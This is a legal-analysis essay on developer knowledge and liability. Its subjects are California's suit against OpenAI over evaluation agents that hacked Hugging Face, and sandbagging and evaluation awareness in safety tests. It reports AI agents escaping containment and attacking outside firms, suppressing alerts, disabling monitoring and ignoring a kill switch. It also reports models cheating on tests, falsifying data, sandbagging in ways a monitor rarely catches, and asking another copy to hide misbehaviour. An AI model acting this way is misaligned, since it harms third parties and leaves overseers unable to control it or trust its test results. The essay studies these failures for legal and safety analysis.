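OpenAI's own security tool raised the alert on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

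The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* differs slightly from OpenAI's report. The complaint says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to the report, the company's own alert came first, and the exchange with Hugging Face linked it to the attack. The discrepancy matters little for when OpenAI learned who had attacked Hugging Face, but it matters more for when OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents, since its staff had seen clear signs of this by 5 July at the latest.

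The independent investigation can't establish what OpenAI staff knew before the attack, which is the question that matters most to California. The fullest public evidence on that question therefore comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators saw only one agent's transcript from before 6 July. They did not examine OpenAI's response. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the researchers said this after the attack, so it doesn't show when they first noticed.

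### Whose knowledge counts as OpenAI's

OpenAI wrote that in early July the importance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. That may well be true, but it is a limited defence because the responders who investigated the June alert were doing the job OpenAI had given them, so a court would probably impute their findings to the company.

Combining what different employees knew is harder. One team saw forbidden internet access in May. Other staff dealt with the alerts in June and July, and somebody approved the restart. If no single person knew enough to recognise the danger, California may want the court to combine their knowledge and treat OpenAI as having understood all of it. American courts disagree about when this is allowed, especially where the law requires actual knowledge.

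There is a good argument against freely combining the facts a large company holds, because some will always look alarming only once someone has put them together. But a company should not benefit from being too poorly organised to connect them, as Spectrum was with its broken coffee jugs. Constructive knowledge handles this better than imputed knowledge, because a court can ask what a reasonable company would have connected. Such a company would fairly clearly have connected an alert in a hacking test with an earlier report of forbidden internet access.

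### What California alleges

California sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, with one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

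Several allegations concern actual knowledge. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and tested "models it knew to be dangerous". It also alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models behave unpredictably and can take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. Most seriously, it claims that OpenAI went ahead with tests despite evidence that its security could not contain the models. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a similar phrase from the filing, "the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight".

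The allegation that OpenAI knew its models had dangerous cyber skills is easier for California to prove, because OpenAI's own ratings show it. The allegation about OpenAI's security would help the state's case much more. Any laboratory that studies a dangerous virus knows that the virus is dangerous, so the important question is whether it had reason to doubt the containment. The best public support for the security allegation is what the responders found on 5 July.

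The rest of the state's case is closer to alleging constructive knowledge. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the flawed test environment, and it points to "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's monitoring. Both allegations could be true even if nobody at OpenAI expected the attack. California also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" the signs, which lets the state avoid choosing between the two before it has seen OpenAI's internal records. That is normal at this stage, because the state makes its allegations on "information and belief" and has yet to prove any of them.

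California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state cites OpenAI's later admissions as evidence, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

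### The count of more than 80 losses of control

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) confirms that this is more than OpenAI had previously disclosed. In *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV relays a report in The Guardian that OpenAI had found about two dozen cases by mid-September, according to a person familiar with the matter. By late September, OpenAI, outside researchers and the Australian prime minister had together made just over 15 cases public.

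Many of the 60 additional cases may have happened before the autumn and been found late, because OpenAI was still going through old logs and expected the review to take months. The 80 cases are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported. Not all were on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, and some may have harmed nobody outside the company.

To use the total as evidence of what OpenAI knew, California needs to establish when the company learned of each incident. If OpenAI knew of 20 losses of control before 7 July, its decision to restart the evaluations would look reckless. If it discovered nearly all of them afterwards, the total mostly shows how poor its monitoring had been. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. A court can order OpenAI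 to produce more, and that may be the lawsuit's most useful result.

SB 53 would probably not have revealed most of these cases, because it generally requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. This gap helps explain why the state is relying on older, more general laws.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened and would keep working with the attorney general (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). IBTimes UK reported after the filing that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

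Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems hacked into places where they should not have been, but a company can be careless in the same way as its rivals, as the court found of the tugboat owners in *The T. J. Hooper*. Pointing to other developers may even help California on foreseeability, because if every major developer had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

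The point about transparency deserves more sympathy. California's account of the warning signs closely matches what OpenAI chose to publish, and a company that had published less would be harder to sue. Wijk and colleagues had a related worry about their own work, that criticism might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in again. A judge could take prompt and complete disclosure into account when setting the penalty. That would give OpenAI credit for its August report, and less for its handling of the subpoenas if the state's complaint about them is right. Exempting published admissions altogether would go too far, since any company could then protect itself by publishing an admission.

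### What knowledge the Unfair Competition Law requires

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California courts do not normally require proof that the company knew it was doing wrong. A practice is fraudulent under the law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed what it said. OpenAI could therefore be found liable for its assurances about strict oversight even if the executives who gave them were sincere.

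This is harsher than SB 53, which exempts statements about catastrophic risk that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. OpenAI may argue that the state is using an older law to avoid SB 53's exemption. That argument has some appeal, but SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in force, and the state's allegations about misleading customers go beyond catastrophic risk.

For the unlawful branch, the required knowledge depends on which other law the company has broken. California's computer-crime statute, for example, applies to a person who "knowingly" gains access to a system without permission. If the state relies on it, OpenAI will answer that no human at the company knew about the access until after it had happened. The court might then have to decide whether an AI agent's apparent awareness that it was breaking in counts as anyone's knowledge. The rules on imputed knowledge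 were written for a company's human agents, not for software.

Under the unfair branch, courts usually weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. OpenAI's knowledge is relevant here but not essential, because testing hacking ability is valuable and a court will want to know how easily OpenAI could have done it more safely.

The penalties are small. If 80 losses of control counted as one violation each, the maximum penalty for two defendants would be $400,000. Counting each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack separately would bring the maximum for that attack to $3.5 million. A court order about how OpenAI contains and monitors its tests would matter much more to the company than either sum.

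### Public nuisance and *People v. ConAgra*

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety, that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The most relevant precedent on a defendant's knowledge is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017). Californian cities and counties sued companies that had, decades earlier, promoted lead paint for use inside homes. A state appeals court upheld the companies' liability but limited the clean-up to homes built before 1951.

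The court in *ConAgra* required proof that the companies promoted lead paint for indoor use with actual knowledge of the hazard this would create. It was not enough that they should have known. But a judge can infer actual knowledge from circumstantial evidence, such as discussions at the time in the company's own publications and its trade association, if that evidence shows that the company must have known.

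It is uncertain whether the actual knowledge requirement also applies to OpenAI. The paint companies sold a product that other people put on their walls, and knowingly promoting it tied them to the harm. OpenAI ran the tests itself, on its own computers. California courts have also allowed nuisance claims based on negligence, so the state can argue that actual knowledge is necessary only when a company is accused of promoting a hazardous product. That seems the better view, since a factory that carelessly lets smoke drift over a town should be liable even if it did not know about the smoke because nobody checked the chimney.

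If the court does apply *ConAgra* strictly, the outcome will depend on how it defines the hazard:

- If the hazard is that the models could carry out serious cyberattacks, OpenAI plainly knew.
- If the hazard is that agents in these evaluations would break through the controls around them, the evidence from 27 June and 5 July is strong enough to support an inference that OpenAI must have known.
- If the hazard is that they would attack an outside company, the public evidence is weaker. Agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI pieced much of this together later, and its report does not show that anyone in charge of the July tests knew.

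The middle definition is the most sensible. The first would make every test of a capable model a knowing hazard, and the last would excuse a company until its agents had attacked a third party. Under the middle definition, California has a good case for the period after 5 July, though OpenAI can still argue that it honestly believed its repairs had solved the problem. Such a belief, even if careless, would count against a finding of actual knowledge.

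To win its nuisance claim, California has to show an effect on the public. This may be harder than proving what OpenAI knew, because the July attack mainly hurt one company. The state relies partly on the possibility of future attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. OpenAI will reply that it has since rebuilt its test systems and that the court therefore has no continuing nuisance to end.

### The run of 20 September

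The strongest answer to that reply is an incident on 20 September, after many of the repairs. An agent in a training run got past OpenAI's controls, and the run allegedly continued for two hours after the company detected the problem. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that OpenAI had to pause training because an agent bypassed several safeguards and did not respond when someone activated a "kill switch".

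If the allegation is correct, OpenAI's knowledge is much easier to prove for this episode than for July. OpenAI would have had actual knowledge of the problem from the moment of detection, and it had learned from the Hugging Face attack what such an agent might do. Two hours would also be four times the 30-minute limit OpenAI had announced in August, if this alarm was serious enough for the limit to apply.

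But it matters whether staff chose to let the run continue or were trying and failing to stop it. A failed kill switch suggests the latter, which would make OpenAI less to blame for those two hours but perhaps more to blame for starting the run without a reliable way to end it. Either explanation helps California argue that the danger had not gone away.

### The access to Australian medical data

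In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal that held medical data. The incident involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly notified the government on 10 September, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the intrusion at the United Nations in late September. In its lawsuit, California mentions access to non-public data on Australian government websites.

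That is 72 to 101 days after the event, depending on the day in June. Most reporting duties depend on when OpenAI found out about the intrusion, however terrible the delay looks. OpenAI told Australia quickly if its review of old logs uncovered the intrusion in early September, but if it already knew in July, it left the Australian government unaware for weeks that an outsider had got into medical records.

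Rules based on constructive knowledge, meaning what a company should have known, can be applied even if the date of discovery remains disputed. From 20 July OpenAI knew that its agents had probably broken into one outside organisation, and a diligent company would have started looking for others. American consumer-product rules allow ten working days for an investigation. Counted from 20 July, that period would have ended on 3 August, more than five weeks before the notice to Australia. Those rules do not apply to OpenAI, and ten days would not have been enough to read all its logs. A sensible first step would have been to search them for government web addresses, which might have been possible in that time.

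The Australian episode can help California prove that OpenAI knew of the danger before the July attack only if somebody at the company knew about the episode by then. An employee who learned in June that agents had entered a government portal would have had a clear warning that they could reach outsiders. If nobody knew until September, the episode would instead support the claim that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, because a reasonable system should have detected OpenAI's agents inside a foreign government's website.

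A developer can also notify one victim and leave others uninformed. Albanese said nobody had told Australia about the agents' visits to US government websites, which OpenAI confirmed only in late September. A government deciding how seriously to take one intrusion would have wanted to know that it was part of a pattern.

### Whether general warnings amount to knowledge

In November 2026 advocacy groups sued five AI developers in a separate case that relies on general warnings by the companies' executives about the dangers of AI. California uses similar material against OpenAI. It points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it quotes current and former employees who fear an irreversible loss of control.

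Such warnings, like the thresholds in a published safety framework, are good evidence that a danger was foreseeable but much weaker evidence that a company actually knew of it. A warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic does not identify a model, a test or a missing safeguard, so a company that heard it would not know what to change. It is usually also a prediction about systems that do not exist yet. In the lead-paint case, by contrast, the hazard came from a known ingredient in the paint the companies were promoting for people's homes.

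Treating general warnings as knowledge would also leave a developer whose executives spoke openly about risk worse off in court than one whose executives said nothing, even if both ran identical tests. Companies would respond by having lawyers remove the warnings, and the public would lose information it needs.

However, a warning can become specific enough to be evidence of what a developer knew. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The company also wrote that without proper safeguards, capable agents could now bypass technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody had ordered. This statement describes OpenAI's own agents and the conditions under which they had become dangerous. It cannot show what the company knew before July,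 but if OpenAI later ran similar agents without those safeguards, it would be strong evidence that the company knew the risk.

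## When a model hides what it can do

In the Hugging Face case, the warning signs were in OpenAI's own logs, even if nobody connected them in time. When a model does worse in a dangerous-capability evaluation than it could have, the developer may have no such signs to find. It sees only a low score and has to decide how far to trust it.

### Sandbagging and the failures that resemble it

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the danger as a model that appears incompetent during a safety audit and shows the dangerous ability after release. Evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether a model is sandbagging or whether elicitation was weak and the model wasn't holding anything back. Better tools and more time should fix weak elicitation but may do nothing about sandbagging.

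Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvalDetectBench* that this awareness undermines a test result if the model behaves differently in tests than after release. But a model could recognise a chemistry exam and still answer as well as it can.

| What happened | Likely effect on the score | What it tells the developer |
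|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Test again with better tools, prompts or more time |
| Sandbagging | Too low | Other low scores from the same model are also in doubt |
| Evaluation awareness | None by itself | Behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use |
| Cheating | Too high for the ability being tested | The model can exploit flaws in a test and sometimes does |

Awareness of being tested most undermines tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it will sabotage a task, because a model that recognises the test can choose to behave well. It undermines a test of ability only if the model then underperforms. A single awareness rate is therefore a poor guide to how far a result can be trusted. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was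 measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly finds that different forms of awareness affect behaviour differently.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tests a model on software tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a skilled person. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, a ten-hour horizon refers to the human's working time and does not mean that the model can run for ten hours.

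In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, METR (2026) got very different results depending on how it counted cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

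| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given, as this is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30%, so the horizon must be shorter than 16 hours. Counting it as success gives 70%, so the horizon must be longer, perhaps much longer if there are few harder tasks to show where the model starts to fail. Leaving out the four attempts gives 50% and a horizon of 16 hours, but based on only six attempts.

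METR did not consider any of its three figures robust, and each depends on an assumption that is hard to check. The lowest is valid only if Sol could not have solved the tasks honestly, but Sol may have taken a shortcut on tasks within its ability. The highest is valid only if finding a flaw in a test shows the skill the test was meant to measure. The third leaves out the attempts in which Sol cheated, which is valid only if those tasks were otherwise typical. Leaving them out also gave METR no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

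The true figure could be below even 11.3 hours, because any cheating METR missed would have counted as success.

These tests can give much more precise estimates. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with almost 900 times for Sol when its cheating is left out.

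### What OpenAI could conclude from the evaluation

METR still reached a conclusion about risk. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

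That was reasonable, but it's weaker than a measurement. The trend can't fully replace a test, because developers test partly to find out whether a new model has departed from it. METR's conclusion also covered only the Critical threshold. OpenAI used its own research tasks to rate Sol below the lower threshold, High, and METR's evaluation gives that rating little support. OpenAI would have been wrong to cite the 11.3 hours as proof that the model was safe, as would a critic who cited the 270 hours as proof of danger.

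The cheating was probably a more useful finding than the time horizon. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, so the company knew about the record cheating rate by 26 June at the latest. Fifteen days later, agents running Sol and another model attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation full of tasks that may have been impossible to solve honestly. METR's post would help California argue that OpenAI had reason to expect its agents to break the rules of a difficult test, though the post did not predict an attack on an outside company. The incidents that OpenAI had already described to METR, which included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, would support the same argument.

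METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these problems and would probably catch worse ones. METR said it could be more worried about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### When testers said that awareness limited their conclusions

OpenAI released such a model ten weeks later. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence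 for or against Astra's alignment.

OpenAI may simply have trained Astra better. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious misconduct flags as Sol, and the gap remained after OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This is evidence of improvement, but the exclusion would miss cases where a model recognized a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

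Apollo had run into the same difficulty in February with Claude Opus 4.6. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, a gentic.news article, quotes Apollo's view that little evidence could be gained "without substantial further experiments". Apollo had found nothing egregious in preliminary testing but thought this result would not mean much without more work. The article goes too far in describing Apollo as effectively unable to do its job.

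There is experimental evidence that a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its test results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about evaluation reduced it. OpenAI also found that Astra reasoned slightly more often about how it would be graded or monitored as training went on, although the change varied between datasets. A developer that checks an early version of a model therefore has to check the final one too.

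A model's awareness of being tested can also make a bad result less alarming. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra hard hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in some runs, but it also often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI did not excuse the attacks on this basis, because in past incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

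### Whether models really sandbag

All of this concerns how models behave. There is less evidence that they hide dangerous abilities, and most of it comes from models that researchers had told to underperform or given a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the search for language in apes, describes two such experiments. In one, researchers instructed the model to answer wrongly when a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. In the other, the model did worse after learning that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a similar chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

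These experiments show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so without such a prompt. Real evaluations don't normally include a note threatening deletion, but safety frameworks are public, so a model trained on public text could learn that high scores lead to restrictions.

OpenAI's tests of Astra are more worrying because they show how hard sandbagging can be to detect. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid being caught, a monitor that checked their reasoning for sandbagging flagged nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. When OpenAI merely told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, Astra did not try to hide what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely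 be unable to catch it reliably".

### Whether concealment excuses the developer

Suppose a developer releases a model after a low score, and someone causes harm using an ability that the model had concealed. The developer's defence would be that no competent tester could have uncovered the ability with the methods available at the time, which is the limit that *Borel*, the asbestos case, put on constructive knowledge.

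This defence depends on what was in the developer's records. In the experiment with the 50% limit, the model's reasoning included a statement that it needed to underperform. A developer that stored such reasoning but never read it would struggle to claim that it could not have discovered the ability. The defence is stronger when a model's reasoning reveals much less, as Astra's does.

The claimant can answer that, to be negligent, the developer only needed to know that its test might have missed a hidden ability. This possibility was public knowledge by February 2026. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models could already distinguish tests from deployment and change their behaviour to suit. A court that held developers to an expert's knowledge would expect them to have read such findings. OpenAI's statement about Astra is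 more damaging than a general warning because it concerns a detection failure that the company itself had measured in a specific model.

The claimant has the better argument, at least for models released in 2026. Even if a developer isn't at fault for failing to find an ability, it can still be careless to assume the ability wasn't there. But it isn't certain that a court would agree, because the old cases involved products that don't behave differently when tested.

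The effect of concealment depends on how much it raises the test's miss rate. In the worked negligence example, a model had a 5% chance of having a dangerous ability, and passing a test that missed 40% of capable models cut this to 2.3%. Suppose sandbagging raises the miss rate to 80%. Of 1,000 models, 40 of the 50 capable ones pass, along with 855 of the harmless ones. The chance that a passing model has the ability is then 40 in 895, or about 4.5%, close to the original 5%. The expected loss from releasing it without safeguards nearly doubles, from $2.3 million to about $4.5 million, so the developer would now have a duty to adopt a $3 million safeguard that it did not have before.

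Concealment might also trigger a reporting duty. Under the American state laws, a model's use of deception to get around controls can be a critical safety incident, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out, as OpenAI's sandbagging tests were. An ordinary biology evaluation isn't designed for that, so sandbagging on one could arguably be a reportable incident even before anyone was hurt. The developer could reply that a test is not a "control". In California, the developer would also have to "discover" the deception before it had to report it, and it may be unable to do so.

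### Widening the margin, testing independently or discarding the result

A developer that cannot fully trust a low score could leave a larger gap between the score and the threshold. The EU's Code of Practice already requires a margin for abilities that tests fail to bring out. Similarly, when a model openly refuses to answer a question, OpenAI counts the refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate. On one set of biology questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% mark that OpenAI uses as a warning.

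Hidden underperformance is harder to correct for, because nobody knows which wrong answers were deliberate. One rough approach is to add back the 16 points that Astra lost when told to sandbag. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, Astra scored 45% after the adjustment for refusals, so adding 16 points would raise it to 61%, above the mark of 54%. OpenAI already treated Astra as High in biology, so its decision would not have changed. But the 16-point drop came from one instruction on a different test, and a model could hold back more. A wider margin therefore helps with moderate sandbagging but does little against a model that can control its score.

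Independent testers have less reason than the developer to accept a convenient result, and they bring tests that the developer did not design. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell simulated tests from real use. Outsiders can also check a developer's reasoning. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including the claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals.

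However, a model can recognise an outsider's test as easily as the developer's, and Apollo's experience with Astra suggests that independent testing alone does little to solve this problem. METR thinks that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring is "impossible" in a traditional evaluation before release, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A duty to seek independent testing should therefore specify how much access and time the testers get, since three days is not enough for a model that may recognise half the tests.

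The most drastic option is to treat the result as missing. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI accepts that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the evaluation can be treated as if the model had seen the test during training. In September, OpenAI usefully distinguished a model that only reasons about grading from one that acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Only acting on it is a good reason to discard a score, though OpenAI still has to judge whether this happened mainly from what the model writes.

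A framework with the "cannot rule out" trigger requires safeguards when a test result is missing. One that requires safeguards only after tests demonstrate a danger does not, so the developer could even benefit from discarding an awkward test. High scores should normally still count even when a model may be hiding what it can do, because only cheating or luck would let it display an ability it lacks.

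Negligence law would probably not require all three measures in every case. A modest margin adds little burden and seems reasonable for any capable model. Discarding a result is a heavier burden, so it should be required only when there is a specific sign of trouble, such as reasoning that apparently changed the model's answers, or a new model scoring well below its predecessor for no obvious reason. Outside testing with deep access makes most sense when a model is near a threshold and the developer has evidence that its own monitoring would miss sandbagging.

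### The limits of suspicion

If a low score can always be explained as concealment, no test can count in a model's favour. A developer would have to treat every model as dangerous and would have little reason to pay for evaluations. The worked example shows that this worry is real. When a $5 million safeguard is the only one available, testing with a 40% miss rate saves the developer about $2.4 million, so it could not excuse skipping a $500,000 test. With an 80% miss rate, testing saves slightly under $500,000, and the developer could argue that the same test was not worth running.

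The 80% figure assumes that sandbagging is affecting the test, and a developer will rarely be sure of that. The developer should therefore estimate the probability of sandbagging and weight the test's miss rate accordingly. Suppose the test misses 80% of capable models if they sandbag and 40% if they don't.

| Chance that a capable model sandbags | Overall miss rate | Chance of the ability after a pass |
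|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 44% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 80% | 4.5% |

A 10% suspicion of sandbagging hardly reduces the reassurance from a pass, so a developer with only a general worry can still rely mostly on its test. A 50% suspicion removes about 40% of that reassurance. Nobody can measure these chances precisely, but a developer can gather evidence to refine its estimates, for example by comparing versions of the same model. OpenAI ran several of its newer biology tests on both Astra and a version trained not to refuse. The two got broadly similar scores, which is mild evidence against selective underperformance, although both could be sandbagging.

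A developer can also make tests more realistic by replaying real tasks. When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, far below the rates Apollo found. This method works well for coding but less well for weapons, because developers have few real weapons tasks to replay.

A legal rule based on a fixed rate of awareness would be a mistake, because the rate depends heavily on the test. Apollo found awareness in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 when comparing it with Sol, according to Forkast, and in 27.7% when comparing GPT-5.5 with Astra. Such a rule would also reward a developer whose model had stopped mentioning its awareness.

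How well a developer knows it can detect sandbagging is a better basis for trusting a low score than how often the model misbehaves. OpenAI's specialised monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors on the knowledge test, even when Sol had been told to hide them. On that evidence, a low score from Sol deserves more trust than the same score from Astra, although Sol misbehaved far more.

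## When an outside tester does not pass on what it found

A developer can also lack evidence because an outside tester holds it. Developers rely on contractors, research groups and public institutes to evaluate their models. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into at least one real organisation's systems during a hacking test. All the tests involved Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. The models should have had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them.

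Anthropic and Google each learned of the earliest break-ins at least two months after they happened. If Irregular knew about them in the meantime, the law might treat the developers as having known too.

### Who knew what, and when

Anthropic found its three incidents itself, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified the incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it told Irregular and contacted the three affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

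The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was preparing to investigate the other three, and disclosed it in September. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that the tester, Irregular, notified Meta of the breach, but gives no date for the notification. According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August, after The Information had reported it earlier that day. Meta promised a full retrospective.

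Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google disclosed the break-ins only after the newspaper asked about them. Google contacted the affected companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, notified authorities. The reports don't give a date for either step or identify the authorities.

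| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the break-ins happened | From April, plus one in January | Not stated | May |
| What Irregular noticed | Nothing until Anthropic's review, according to Anthropic | The breach, at an unknown date | The breaches, by late July |
| When the developer found out | 24 July, and August for the January incident | Probably late July | Late July |
| When the victims learned | From 27 July for the first three incidents | Not stated | Not stated |
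| When the public learned | 30 July, and September for the January incident | 5 August | 18 September |

Irregular heard from Anthropic on 27 July and had told the other developers by the end of the month. It most likely checked its other customers' tests after Anthropic's call and reported what it found within days. But without Irregular's internal records, outsiders cannot rule out that an employee saw something in May.

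Google's silence should be judged separately, because it knew about the break-ins for about seven weeks and chose not to publish. It argued that they had caused no harm and compared them to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, replied that models were going out of bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks. Cable has the better argument, since a bug bounty depends on an invitation and these companies had not agreed to the test. Still, telling the victims mattered more than telling the public, and if Google told the victims in early August, it met its most urgent responsibility.

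### When the law imputes a tester's knowledge

American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute. It defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and subject to the principal's control.

Under section 5.03, a principal has notice of a fact if the fact is material to its agent's duties and the agent knows it or has reason to know it, even if the agent never passed it on. "Reason to know" means that a reasonable person would infer the fact from what the agent already knows. The rule governs the principal's legal relations with third parties, such as a hacked company that sues, and stops a business from keeping itself ignorant by delegating.

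Whether a tester counts as the developer's agent can greatly change when a deadline falls. Suppose a law gave Google ten days from learning of a break-in to warn the victims, and someone at Irregular had noticed the May break-ins as they happened. The ten days would have run out by early June if Irregular was Google's agent, but around 10 August if it was not.

Section 5.03 has two exceptions, one of which is that the law does not impute a fact to the principal if the agent owes someone else a duty to keep it secret. This exception matters when a contractor has several competing customers. If Anthropic told Irregular about its own incidents in confidence on 27 July, Google did not acquire notice of them through Irregular. Google could still acquire notice through Irregular of what had happened in Google's own tests.

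The other exception, in section 5.04, covers an agent who acts adversely to the principal, intending to serve only its own purposes or someone else's. It might cover a contractor that hid a break-in purely to protect its reputation, but it would not cover one that kept quiet partly because it thought the developer would prefer not to know. Nothing in the three disclosures suggests that Irregular did either.

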